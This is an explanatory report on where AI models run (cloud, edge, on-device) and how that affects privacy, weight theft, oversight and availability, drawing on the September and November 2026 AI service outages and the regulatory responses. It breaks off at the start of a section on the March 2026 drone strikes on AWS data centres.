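# Centralised cloud and edge computing: how the place where AI runs affects its security and safety

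## What cloud, edge and on-device AI are, and how dispersal changes risk

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and software from a company that runs them in its own data centres. A few very large companies dominate this business, and most AI services run on their machines. When someone asks ChatGPT or Claude a question, it travels over the internet to a data centre, possibly on another continent, where a trained model running on specialised chips produces the answer. Edge computing uses a machine nearer the user, which may be in a small data centre in the same city, in the user's own office or in the user's pocket. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, so a phone that does this by itself performs on-device inference.

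Whether moving AI out of a data centre makes anyone safer depends on what they want to protect and from whom. Advocates of edge computing often call it safer because a question that never leaves the phone cannot leak from a data centre. But data centres have guards, round-the-clock security staff and people whose job is to install updates, and the cupboard that holds an office server rarely has any of these. Tracing a single prompt, the text a user sends to a model, makes it clearer what needs protecting and from whom.

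### The route of a prompt

Suppose someone uses a phone app to ask a chatbot about a lump under their skin. Before the message leaves the phone, the app encrypts it with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard encryption for web traffic. TLS hides the message's content but not its size, timing or destination address.

The encrypted packets travel by radio to a mobile mast or Wi-Fi router, then through the internet provider's cables. This stretch is called the access network. Its operator can record that the phone contacted an AI service at 11:15 pm and how many bytes went each way, but cannot read the question.

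Next, the packets usually reach a content delivery network (CDN), a company's worldwide set of servers that receives users' traffic and passes it to the service they are using. Cloudflare, which runs one, serves about 20% of the world's websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). A CDN keeps copies of ordinary web pages close to readers so that the pages load faster. It cannot store a chatbot's answers in advance because the model generates them on request, so for a chatbot it mostly filters and forwards traffic.

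The CDN matters for privacy because the phone's encryption ends there. In an account of one of its own outages, Cloudflare (2025) explained that a request first terminates at the company's HTTP and TLS layer, then passes through a core proxy that applies each customer's security rules, and then goes on to the customer's servers if they need to supply the content. The CDN's machines therefore briefly hold the question in readable form. A new encrypted connection normally carries it onwards.

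That connection leads to a cloud region, a group of data centres in one part of the world. Providers divide a region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres, and design the zones to fail independently. A gateway in the region decrypts the request again, checks the user's account and passes the text to a server that holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Many other services surround that server. Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) lists storage for training data, weights and outputs, logging systems, identity and access management, and the software that loads and scales models, and points out that each brings its own kinds of flaw. A copy of the question may remain in the chat history or a log. The CDN, the cloud's owner and the AI company that rents from that owner may all have had the technical means to read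 the question by this point, unless special protected hardware shut some of them out.

The model processes the whole prompt, then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The service streams the tokens back along the same route as the model produces them, so the user sees the answer appear gradually. Streaming also enables an attack called Whisper Leak, in which an eavesdropper can guess at topics from the size and timing of encrypted packets.

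The network delay is shorter than the distance suggests. Jang and Morabito (2025), in *Edge-First Language Model Inference*, measured the delay to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity from various parts of the world and found that it ranged from about 48 milliseconds to several hundred. Waiting for a free chip can take longer. For *WANSpec* (2026), researchers sent requests from seven Amazon cloud regions to a Claude model in six regions over three days. The nearest region usually answered first, but at times its queue was so long that a region on another continent answered sooner. A service that routes purely for speed could therefore send the same user's questions to different countries at different hours. The user would not notice, but a different government might then have legal power over the data.

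### What changes when the model moves

If the model runs on an edge server in the same city, the prompt travels only through the access network and one small site. It avoids the long-distance cables and may also bypass the CDN. Whoever runs the site still receives the readable prompt, and someone listening on the access network can still see the size and timing of the encrypted packets.

The small site also has less hardware. *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) ran models of up to seven billion weights on a near-edge server with a single Nvidia T4, a graphics chip with 16 gigabytes of memory. On 1,531 multiple-choice exam questions, none of these models matched GPT-4o, a cloud model from 2024, which got about 80% right. All of the models in that test are old or small by the standards of late 2026, but a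 server still cannot run a model that does not fit in its memory.

Designers deal with the limited capacity of edge devices by sending excess requests to the cloud. Jang and Morabito simulated a system in which local devices handle requests up to a limit and redirect the rest to a commercial cloud model. Users of such a system may have no way to tell whether a prompt stayed local or went to the cloud.

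Self-hosting means running a model on machines one administers oneself, whether owned or rented. It usually requires an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. A hospital that self-hosts on its own premises can keep patients' records inside its own network, but its staff take over work that the provider's staff did before, such as installing patches and deciding who may log in. Self-hosted models often run on rented machines elsewhere. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), a survey of self-hosted model servers reachable from the public internet, found many of them clustered at a few cloud and CDN companies, because those companies rent out machines cheaply and easily. More than 100,000 others were spread across many smaller hosts. An organisation with a server in the first group no longer relies on an AI company to run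 its model, but it still relies on a cloud or CDN company for the machine.

On-device inference can work without a network connection, because the phone stores the weights, does the arithmetic and shows the answer itself. But "local" describes only where the computation happens. *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), a study that Google commissioned from the security consultancy NCC Group, notes that even when a model answers every request on the device, the model itself and data connected with it can come from or go somewhere else. An app whose model runs entirely on the phone can still upload its chat history as a backup.

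Models that run on local hardware are again less capable. In Jang and Morabito's test on school-level maths problems, GPT-4 in the cloud scored 97%, a seven-billion-weight model on a powerful edge board scored 91%, and a three-billion-weight model on a smaller board scored 80%. The developer also no longer sees what people do with the model, and the weights sit on hardware that strangers own.

### What there is to lose, and to whom

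Five assets are at stake whether AI runs in the cloud, at the edge or on a device. The first is availability, which means the service answers when people need it. The second is the prompt in transit from the user to the model. The third is stored prompts, which are a separate asset because chat histories and logs accumulate in one place for months, while a prompt is in transit for only a second or two. The fourth is the model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission and can try to train its safeguards away, so theft from phones and edge devices is a separate problem. The fifth is the ability to monitor and correct a model. A company that runs its model centrally can notice a user who is trying to build malware, close the account, and replace a faulty version for everyone on the same afternoon.

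These assets face different adversaries. An outsider has no legitimate access and gets in through a software flaw, a stolen password or an unsecured entry point. Outsiders threaten every arrangement and may target any of these assets. A passive network observer, perhaps at an internet provider or on a café's Wi-Fi, records traffic without decrypting or altering it. On-device inference leaves this observer nothing to record as long as the app stays offline. A nearby edge server only shortens the network path the observer could monitor.

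A cloud provider's insiders are the employees and contractors whose jobs give them access to its machines. An organisation that self-hosts on its own hardware no longer has to trust those insiders, but it has to trust its own system administrator instead. That may be a good trade for a bank with a careful IT department, but probably not for a dental practice whose administrator has little training.

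Governments can obtain data from cloud providers by legal order, without breaking into their systems. Stan (2026), in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk*, lists the US CLOUD Act among analysts' worries about Britain's dependence on American providers. The law lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. A government can also order a provider to cut off a customer. An organisation that keeps its data on its own machines can still be ordered to hand it over, but the order has to go to the organisation itself, so it knows about the order and can consult a lawyer.

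The remaining adversary is whoever holds the device. The threat to the user's data comes from a thief, a repair shop or a jealous partner, but the threat to the weights and safeguards can come from the user. NCC Group includes "general users" among the threat actors in its model of on-device AI, because some of them will want to disable the developer's filters. A security analysis therefore has to treat the user both as someone to protect and as a possible attacker. This conflict hardly arises in a data centre, because users never touch the machine. NCC Group also warns that a capable state should be assumed to play all of these roles, possibly at once.

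### How concentrated hosting is

Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 61% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, cites figures from the analyst firm Synergy Research Group that give Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% of the quarter's $168 billion. A year earlier, Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the three at 63% of $107 billion. Their combined share has therefore fallen slightly, while total spending has grown by more than half. Some of the newcomers are AI companies. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, has 3%, and Anthropic and the AI-focused cloud company CoreWeave have 2% each.

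Ownership of the chips that AI runs on is even more concentrated. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI converts each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips based on its top speed, and its data do not cover all chips. The percentages are therefore rough, but the share has probably risen.

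The companies that own AI hardware are often not the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By its median estimate, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and roughly half of its computing that year served its products, which have around a billion users. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

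Keeping accounts with both ChatGPT and Claude would not have helped much on 18 November 2025. A fault in Cloudflare's bot-detection software set off an outage of about five and a half hours, which hit ChatGPT and reportedly Claude too. Chapman (2025), in *Cloudflare outage impacts thousands, disrupts transit systems, ChatGPT, X and more*, also lists an online game and New Jersey's public transport among the services affected. The two competing AI services used mostly different cloud providers but shared a failure domain, the set of systems that a single fault can bring down together. Cloud market shares do not show this dependency, because Cloudflare sits between the user and the cloud. The AI service outages of September and November 2026 raised the same question about shared computing capacity.

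DFRLab's *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud* (2023) uses the term "compounded dependence" for many organisations relying on the same few technologies, some of them obscure parts deep inside the cloud. It also describes a loss of control and visibility. Some banks told the US Treasury that they learned how many data centres they depended on only when something broke. Governments also rely heavily on a few providers. Stan reports that 95% of British central and local public bodies spent money on the largest cloud providers in 2023/24, and that £9.9 billion of the £17.7 billion they paid to major technology suppliers went to those providers or their resellers. Britain's competition authority found that Amazon and Microsoft have entrenched market power, but it settled for voluntary commitments. DFRLab thinks cloud systems may well be safer than an organisation's own in many respects, though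 they add risks that an organisation's own systems do not have. It does not advise organisations to leave the cloud.

### Does edge computing shrink the attack surface?

*Exploring the Next AI Frontier*, an article by the American think tank R Street Institute, traces the term "edge computing" to the 1990s, when engineers wanted faster responses for connected devices. Security became an argument for it later, for two main reasons. Data that travels less is harder to intercept, and a device that computes for itself keeps working when the network fails. Both reasons are sound but incomplete, and the same article also says that the attack surface expands as AI runs on more devices. R Street's shorter companion piece, *Securing the Future of AI at the Edge*, says that decentralisation reduces reliance on a single endpoint but can broaden the attack surface.

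A system's attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can try to enter, observe or disrupt it. Researchers disagree about whether edge computing makes it larger or smaller. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (May 2026) wrote in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 works, that processing data on the device "reduces the attack surface". Sen and Dasgupta (November 2026) wrote in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that spreading AI over many devices "expands the attack surface".

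The two teams consider different systems. Tsiatsikas and colleagues consider a user whose data would otherwise have gone to a remote server. Processing the data on the user's device removes the access network, the CDN, the gateway and the provider's logs as places where something can go wrong, leaving only the device. The asset is the user's data, and the adversaries are observers and outsiders along the route. Sen and Dasgupta consider an operator that has moved from one guarded building to thousands of devices in factories, streets and remote installations. A stranger can walk up to one of these devices and might extract a key or load false firmware (the basic software that starts a device). The devices are of many makes, which makes it hard to update them all, and some stay unpatched for a long time. Here the assets include the keys, the model and the correct working of the system, and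 the main adversary has physical access to the device.

Each count is right for its own system. The evidence in the May review even supports part of the November argument. About a quarter of the attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues collected concern the theft of models and other intellectual property. Roughly a third concern adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong, and the team found no matching defence papers for these. These shares reflect what researchers choose to study and are weak evidence of how often attacks happen, but researchers would not have produced this literature if on-device AI faced no threats.

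An attack surface is the number of points where an attacker could try to get into a system. It also doesn't measure how likely an attempt at each point is to succeed or how much the attacker could then reach, and a decision about where to keep ten million people's data needs to account for both.

### Ten million records, in one place or in ten thousand

In a hypothetical case, one provider holds the records of 10 million users, and each year there is a 1% chance that an attacker gets all of them. The expected loss, meaning the average over very many years, is 1% of 10 million, or 100,000 records a year. No single year matches that average, because the provider loses either all the records or none.

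Suppose instead that the same records are spread over 10,000 sites with 1,000 users each. These sites have smaller budgets and no night shift, so we assume each has a 5% chance of a breach per year. On average, 500 sites are breached each year and 500,000 records are lost, five times as many as before. If the breaches are independent, the loss varies little from year to year. The standard deviation is about 22 sites, so the annual loss is nearly always between 450,000 and 550,000 records. Losing every record in one year would require a breach at all 10,000 sites, and the probability of that is 0.05 to the power of 10,000, which is practically zero.

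These figures assume that the sites fail independently. Suppose instead that they all run the same software, and that each year there is a 1% chance that attackers find a flaw in it and use it against every site before anyone can repair it. The failures are then correlated, meaning that they happen together because they share a cause. The chance of losing all 10 million records returns to 1%, the same as with the single provider, and the steady leak of records continues in the other years.

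| Arrangement | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing everything in a year | Yearly risk for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, 1% chance of a total breach | 100,000 records | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 independent sites, 5% chance each | 500,000 records | practically zero | 5% |
| The same sites with a 1% chance of a shared flaw | 595,000 records | 1% | 5.95% |

To calculate the last row, let *p* be the chance that a site is compromised on its own and *q* the chance of the shared flaw. One user's risk is then *q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*, here 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595, and multiplying by 10 million gives the expected loss. Even if *p* were zero, the shared flaw would cause an average loss of 100,000 records a year, so with these numbers the dispersed system can at best match the single provider.

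As the right-hand column shows, an individual user gains nothing from other people's records being stored elsewhere, and cares only about the security of the place that holds their own. Governments, insurers and the public are the ones who benefit when a total loss becomes impossible.

The invented percentages are open to argument. A long, expensive attack is worthwhile against a store of 10 million records but usually not against one of 1,000, so dispersal might lower the chance of a deliberate attack on any one site. However, attackers can automatically scan the whole internet for a known weakness, which lets them find and attack small sites with little effort. A single provider can fix a weakness once for all its users, whereas 10,000 administrators each have to learn of it before they can fix their own systems.

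Computers in different places can share a flaw if they run the same software. In July 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, software that lets programs in containers (sealed packages that keep one customer's work apart from another's) use Nvidia chips. The flaw let a hostile program break out of its container. The Atlantic Council notes that it affected customers whichever cloud provider they used. An office server with the same toolkit would have had the same flaw. By 2024 someone had planted a backdoor in certain versions of XZ Utils, a tool that comes with the Linux operating system, but many varieties of Linux had not yet adopted those versions. NCC Group credits this diversity with preventing a much larger disaster.

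Variety lowers *q* but tends to raise *p*, because mixed fleets are difficult to patch, as Sen and Dasgupta describe. An operator who standardises 10,000 sites on one well-maintained system will have fewer small breaches, but will also recreate the single failure domain that dispersal was supposed to remove.

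## The AI service outages of September and November 2026

Two outages in the autumn of 2026 each disrupted several AI services at once. On 3 September, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed for some users within the same few hours. On 12 November, a fault in Microsoft's network locked most of its business email customers out of their mailboxes for almost a day and also disrupted Copilot, its AI assistant. Both outages affected availability, and no attacker seems to have been involved. Microsoft has explained the November outage in detail, but the September one remains partly unexplained.

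### Three chatbots on 3 September

Anthropic's status page showed raised error rates on several Claude models from about 13:23 UTC. Seven minutes later, Grok started to fail on the web, in its phone apps and through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a model. Grok belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives these start times. More than an hour later, a routing error (a fault in how a network directs requests) shut some users out of OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives OpenAI's start time and the end times below.

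| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 13:23 | by 16:16 | an "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:00 for the slowest services | an outage at its compute centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | about 14:43 | about 15:17 | a routing error |

The end time for Grok is estimated from SpaceXAI's status page, which showed some services down for about three and a half hours. On these figures, all three companies had trouble at the same time for 34 minutes. OpenAI logged a second period of errors later. Many requests still got through, because a raised error rate means only that a service fails more often than usual.

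Outages at single AI companies are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down together. Some reports added Google's Gemini as a fourth because its users were also complaining. But Google acknowledged no incident, and according to CircleID, its service history shows none for that day.

SpaceXAI later confirmed the outage in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". SpaceX uses its computing capacity for Grok and also rents it out to tenants including Anthropic. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, rents for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX had struggled to use the site for training its own models across several campuses. Connections to two other campuses more than ten miles away were too slow, the network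 equipment was ageing, and the building held a mixture of Nvidia chip generations. These difficulties are not evidence of what caused the September outage.

The Memphis outage probably hit both Grok and Claude. Their failures began seven minutes apart, Anthropic blamed its infrastructure, and SpaceXAI apologised to partners, which suggests that some were affected. This remains an inference, because Anthropic did not identify an outside supplier and the published wording of SpaceXAI's apology does not identify Anthropic or Colossus 1. CircleID calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure, although by its own times Claude's errors came first. That discrepancy probably matters little, since two companies can easily notice the same event several minutes apart. Claude also runs largely on Amazon's and Google's machines, so losing one site should have raised its error rate without stopping it completely,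 which is roughly what happened.

OpenAI has no similar connection to Memphis. SpaceX is not one of OpenAI's main suppliers of computing capacity, and OpenAI's errors began 80 minutes after Claude's. OpenAI also gave a specific cause inside its own systems. People who could not reach Claude or Grok may well have turned to ChatGPT, and a sudden rise in traffic can expose a weakness in routing, but OpenAI has not said that this happened. Microsoft's Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents when the technology site Ars Technica checked their status pages that day. The companies behind Claude, Grok and ChatGPT could still share a supplier that no public status page covers. By early December, none of the three seems to have published an explanation that links the failures.

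### How Microsoft's gateway failed on 12 November

Exchange Online is the email service in Microsoft 365, a package of office software. Connections to it pass through a large group of servers that Microsoft calls the networking gateway, which also serves many other Microsoft 365 products. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) compares these servers to a front door.

In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a Windows fix on the gateway servers. The fix had a defect that, under heavy load, could cause competing processes inside a server to block one another until the machine stopped responding, a problem called lock contention. Newer machines with many processor cores were more prone to it. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because its laboratory had used less powerful machines and a different mix of traffic. The fix also caused no trouble in real use for more than three months.

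Three ordinary conditions then coincided, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026): reduced server capacity, a shift of traffic from the meeting and chat service Teams, and the daily peak in North America. The Teams traffic had moved automatically from another gateway about 15 hours before the outage. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of use, which Microsoft's preliminary account attributed to an unrelated problem on 11 November and the final report attributes to planned maintenance. The company says the gateway still had enough spare capacity, and that the three conditions together would have been harmless without the defect.

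At 16:20 UTC, late morning on the American east coast, servers began to lock up. Microsoft's traffic controls redirected their requests to servers that still worked. This is normally the right response, because a server usually fails from a fault of its own. Here the servers were failing because of load, so each failure increased the load on the rest. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, describing a cascade in which "the same amount of load was spread across fewer servers".

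As more servers fail, the load on the rest rises faster and faster. Suppose 100 servers share the traffic equally. If 14 fail, each of the remaining 86 carries about 16% more than normal. If 50 fail, each of the others carries twice the normal load, and if 80 fail, five times. In general, when a fraction *f* of the servers has failed, each remaining server carries 1/(1 − *f*) times its normal load. The last few servers are therefore almost certain to fail too, even if nothing is wrong with them. Microsoft's gateway was less uniform than this example, but more than 80% of its servers stopped responding in under two hours.

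*Microsoft Works To Address Massive Outage Across Copilot, Teams* (Millward, 2026) tracks the company's public notices hour by hour. Microsoft did not announce until 19:31 UTC, more than three hours after the outage began, that the extra load came from missing servers and not from more traffic. Until then, the outage could easily have looked to outsiders like a surge in traffic.

The failure also crossed regions, although Microsoft had barriers that should have confined it to one. The preliminary report did not explain why the barriers failed. Distance gave little protection because servers everywhere had the same defect and the traffic controls kept sending requests to whichever servers still worked.

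### Why the recovery took a day

Restarted servers faced a queue of requests and went down again. Microsoft's automatic recovery tools could not handle so many unresponsive machines at once, according to Lamanna, and its usual ways of undoing a change were little use because the change was months old. Engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier code. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours into the outage. They took large groups of servers out of service, sometimes more than half of a region's, changed the code and restarted them before letting users back in.

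Webmail was working normally worldwide by 14:17 UTC. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the main impact ended at 16:10, after 23 hours and 50 minutes, but Microsoft did not declare the incident resolved until 04:15 on 14 November. Some customers were cut off for less time, including Redmond (2026), who reports in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* having no working email for nearly 18 hours. A customer cut off for the full period would have had the service for at most 96.7% of November.

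Several Microsoft products depended on the same gateway, so its failure affected all of them. Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office apps came back sooner than email because Microsoft could move them to other infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that Exchange Online, the email service, was too large to move in the same way.

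### What stopped working

Microsoft lists Microsoft 365 Copilot among the affected services, and Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, reported that many customers could not reach it at all. For others the effects were narrower. According to Office Watch, most of the trouble was in the parts of Copilot that depend on Exchange Online. Summarising the morning's emails, for example, requires access to the mailbox as well as a language model. The defect was in the gateway, so a working model would still have failed at this task if it could not reach the mailbox.

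A more reliable model would not have helped Copilot's users on 12 November. This dependence on other services is likely to spread as companies connect AI systems to their calendars, files and customer records. Each connection makes the assistant more useful but also adds another service that has to be working.

The outage also weakened some of Microsoft's security tools. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) relays a Neowin article about Microsoft's final report. A Microsoft Defender feature that removes delivered emails once the company learns they are malicious ran late because new information about threats was not arriving. Another feature checks links before users open them, and during the outage some users may have seen an option to skip the check. Microsoft found no evidence that an attack caused the outage, but for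 some hours an ordinary phishing email had a better chance of success. The company also says it eventually delivered all queued business email. Some messages to personal mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired, and their senders received failure notices.

### How often AI services fail

Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, studied service problems that American users reported on the website Downdetector between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises the study, which covered 3.72 million reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and the clouds of Amazon and Microsoft. Ookla counted a disruption day whenever one service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. The four AI services had six such days in total in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter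 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

The eightfold rise in disruption days over a year may partly reflect Claude's growing popularity. Claude accounts for 39 of the 51 days, and its median number of daily reports is a poor baseline. The service had almost no reports in early 2025 and a steady number only from mid-July, as more people started to use it. The quiet months make up about 40% of the study and lower the median, so by 2026 a day with ten times that many reports might have been fairly ordinary for a much more popular service. ChatGPT, which was already popular when the study began, had only two disruption days in the first quarter of 2026. Its typical number of daily reports was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, although it also had the largest single peak, about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025.

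The services other than Claude had 12 disruption days in early 2026, at least twice as many as in early 2025, when they had at most six. Gemini had seven of the 12, and growth in users may explain part of that number too.

User reports have other limits. A person who complains may have a broken router or may only have read that the service is down. The complaints about Gemini on 3 September could be an example. The number of complaints is also a poor measure of how many customers lost service. CRN's *Microsoft Copilot Outage Disrupts Users, Company Investigates* gives a peak of 486 reports about Copilot in a smaller incident, yet the head of one IT company said that neither his firm nor its customers had noticed any problem. A business whose software calls a model thousands of times an hour may lose every call without anyone reporting it on Downdetector. The figures are good evidence that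 AI outages now annoy many more people than they did in early 2025, but much weaker evidence that each service has become less reliable.

In the first quarter of 2026, Claude had 39 disruption days out of 90 and ChatGPT had two. These figures help show whether separate faults could plausibly have coincided on 3 September. If the disruptions were unrelated, both services would be expected to have one on the same day 39 × 2 / 90 times a quarter, or a little less than once. The true rate is probably lower, because the method inflates Claude's count, and a coincidence within the same hour is rarer than one within the same day. Even so, ChatGPT could fail on a day when Claude was already disrupted without a hidden common cause.

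### Would local models have helped?

A model on the user's own laptop would have kept answering during both outages. This would have been very useful on 3 September, when a programmer who lost access to Claude Code or Codex could have carried on with a weaker open-weight model, and a firm could have kept simple jobs such as sorting customer messages running on its own server.

The benefit would have been smaller for anyone self-hosting on rented hardware, which can fail too. If the Memphis outage did affect Claude, Anthropic was in that position, because it controlled the model and the software but depended on another company's data centre.

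On 12 November a local model would have helped less. It could have drafted a letter, but it could not have fetched new mail from Exchange Online or sent a reply through it. A mail server outside Microsoft's gateway would have helped. Microsoft's final report says the defect was specific to a configuration used by Exchange Online and absent from the standard version of Windows, so an organisation that ran its own mail server on Windows would not have had it. Moving the work would therefore have avoided this fault altogether, unlike the flaw in Nvidia's container software.

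But an organisation's own systems can fail too. In the same week as the Microsoft outage, systems that the bank JPMorgan runs on its own premises also failed. One such failure does not show how often private systems break down compared with Microsoft's. A fair comparison is difficult because companies rarely publish a report when their own server stops working, whereas a Microsoft outage makes the news in dozens of countries. JPMorgan can also call on far more engineers than most organisations. If a small law firm's only mail server breaks on a Friday evening, it may well stay broken until Monday, much longer than 24 hours. But only that firm loses its email, and the courts and the opposing firm can carry on working.

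A sensible compromise is to normally use the cloud and keep a local model for the few tasks that cannot wait. A clinic might accept a slower, less capable model for transcribing notes if the alternative is no transcription. It would have to buy a machine that sits idle most of the time, keep its software up to date, and practise switching to it. It would also need to store and protect local copies of any documents the model has to read.

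### A second provider

Many organisations would find it easier to open an account with another AI company. The usual advice, in the words of an executive quoted by CRN, is to "never let a single vendor become a single point of failure". The choice of backup matters, however. On 3 September, Claude had trouble for about 173 minutes. ChatGPT worked normally for all but 34 of those minutes, or about 80% of the time, not counting OpenAI's second period of errors. Grok would have been nearly useless as a backup because it began to fail seven minutes after Claude and was among the last to recover.

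The customer could not easily have known this in advance. Claude and Grok come from rival companies, with different models and apps. A careful buyer might have read in the business news that Anthropic rented a data centre from SpaceX, but could not have known how much of Claude's traffic went there. Two suppliers are good backups for each other only to the extent that they do not share suppliers of their own, and the companies publish little about their suppliers.

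Opening a spare account with a second AI company costs almost nothing, but a working backup is more expensive. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so engineers have to adapt and test their prompts for both companies' models, and do it again whenever either company releases a new version. Reserved computing capacity costs money even when nobody uses it. The second company also receives some of the organisation's data, which gives attackers and governments another place to look for it.

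Switching to a backup also takes time, and someone has to notice that it is needed. Microsoft admitted that its first notice to customers on 12 November came about 20 minutes after the widespread impact began. Its first post on X about Exchange Online came at 17:54 UTC, more than an hour and a half after the official start. Customers who wait for an announcement will lose much of the benefit of a backup, so their own software should monitor for errors and switch automatically.

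Automatic switching can be dangerous if everyone does it. If a large AI company's service fails and all its business customers send their requests to its nearest rival, the rival has to handle the extra load, as the surviving servers in Microsoft's gateway did. It may not have enough spare chips, because idle chips are expensive. A backup still makes a firm safer, but it becomes less reliable as more firms adopt the same plan, unless they also agree to send only their most urgent work.

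### Interoperability and competition law

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wants to address the concentration of the cloud market itself. In *Outage Chaos*, written for the EFF a few days after the Microsoft outage, Mir (2026) argues that society relies too heavily on a few cloud monopolists. Mir mentions other recent outages at Apple, banks, courts and airlines, and compares losing a vital service through error to a government-ordered internet shutdown. Mir calls for effective antitrust law and interoperability requirements.

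Interoperability means products from different companies can work together, for example because they use the same formats and interfaces. If every AI company accepted requests in the same form and let customers export their files, chat histories and settings, a backup would be cheaper to maintain. Antitrust law, which restrains companies with too much market power, could block a merger, stop a provider from charging customers heavily to leave, or in an extreme case break up a company.

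Email shows both the value of interoperability and its limits. Mail between organisations already travels by open standards, so customers of other providers could keep writing to one another on 12 November, and messages to Exchange Online could wait in a queue. But Microsoft's customers could not open their mailboxes, because the contents were inside Exchange Online. A right to move your data is of little use during an outage if you have not already made a copy. Interoperability would therefore make it easier for customers to prepare for an outage, but would not remove the need to do so.

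Standards take years to agree and can hold back new features, since a company that invents a feature has to wait for others to support it or leave it out of the common interface. Breaking up a provider would also lose some advantages of size, because a smaller company may have fewer spare servers and fewer engineers on call overnight. Competition also does not guarantee independence. There were several competing AI companies on 3 September, and two of them may have failed together because one ran on the other's infrastructure. A competition authority that looked only at the market for chatbots would have missed that link.

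### Supervision of critical providers

The European Union has taken another approach for finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, assess whether they rely too much on one supplier, and have a plan for leaving suppliers that support important functions. It also lets the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities designate suppliers as critical and supervise them directly. The first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

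The supervisors can demand documents, inspect a provider's premises and recommend changes. They can fine a provider that refuses to cooperate with their enquiries, but a provider may reject a recommendation if it explains why. National authorities can then, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service.

An inspector would probably not have found the defect in Microsoft's gateway, since Microsoft's own engineers missed it in testing and then for three months in operation. But even without knowing about the bug, an inspector could reasonably have asked whether the company had tested the barriers between its regions under heavy load, or what would happen to Exchange Online if the gateway failed. Inspectors could also ask providers which suppliers they share, and get answers that customers never see.

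The critical providers pay fees to cover the cost of their supervision. Banks have to maintain registers and exit plans, and suppliers of every size have to accept stricter contracts. A large cloud company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over thousands of customers, but a small competitor cannot, so the rules may slightly favour the companies whose dominance they are supposed to make safer. DORA's requirements also cover only the financial sector. A hospital that used Exchange Online on 12 November lost its email just as a bank did, but DORA did not require the hospital to have an exit plan.

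## Drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, March 2026

At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The repair was harder than Microsoft's in November, when email was restored within about a day because the servers were undamaged and only needed different code. Six months after the strikes, AWS told customers that some of their data was permanently lost. The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites Reuters as reporting that the UAE strike was the first known military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data centre.

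### What the drones hit

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. At 12:25 UTC on 1 March, customers of the data company Snowflake began losing access to its service in the UAE. Snowflake's incident report, *AWS* (2026), attributes the disruption to a power outage at its cloud provider. EnterpriseAM reported that for the first day AWS said only that "objects" had caused sparks and fire. 404 Media reported that the fire department cut off both the mains supply and the backup generators while it fought the fire.

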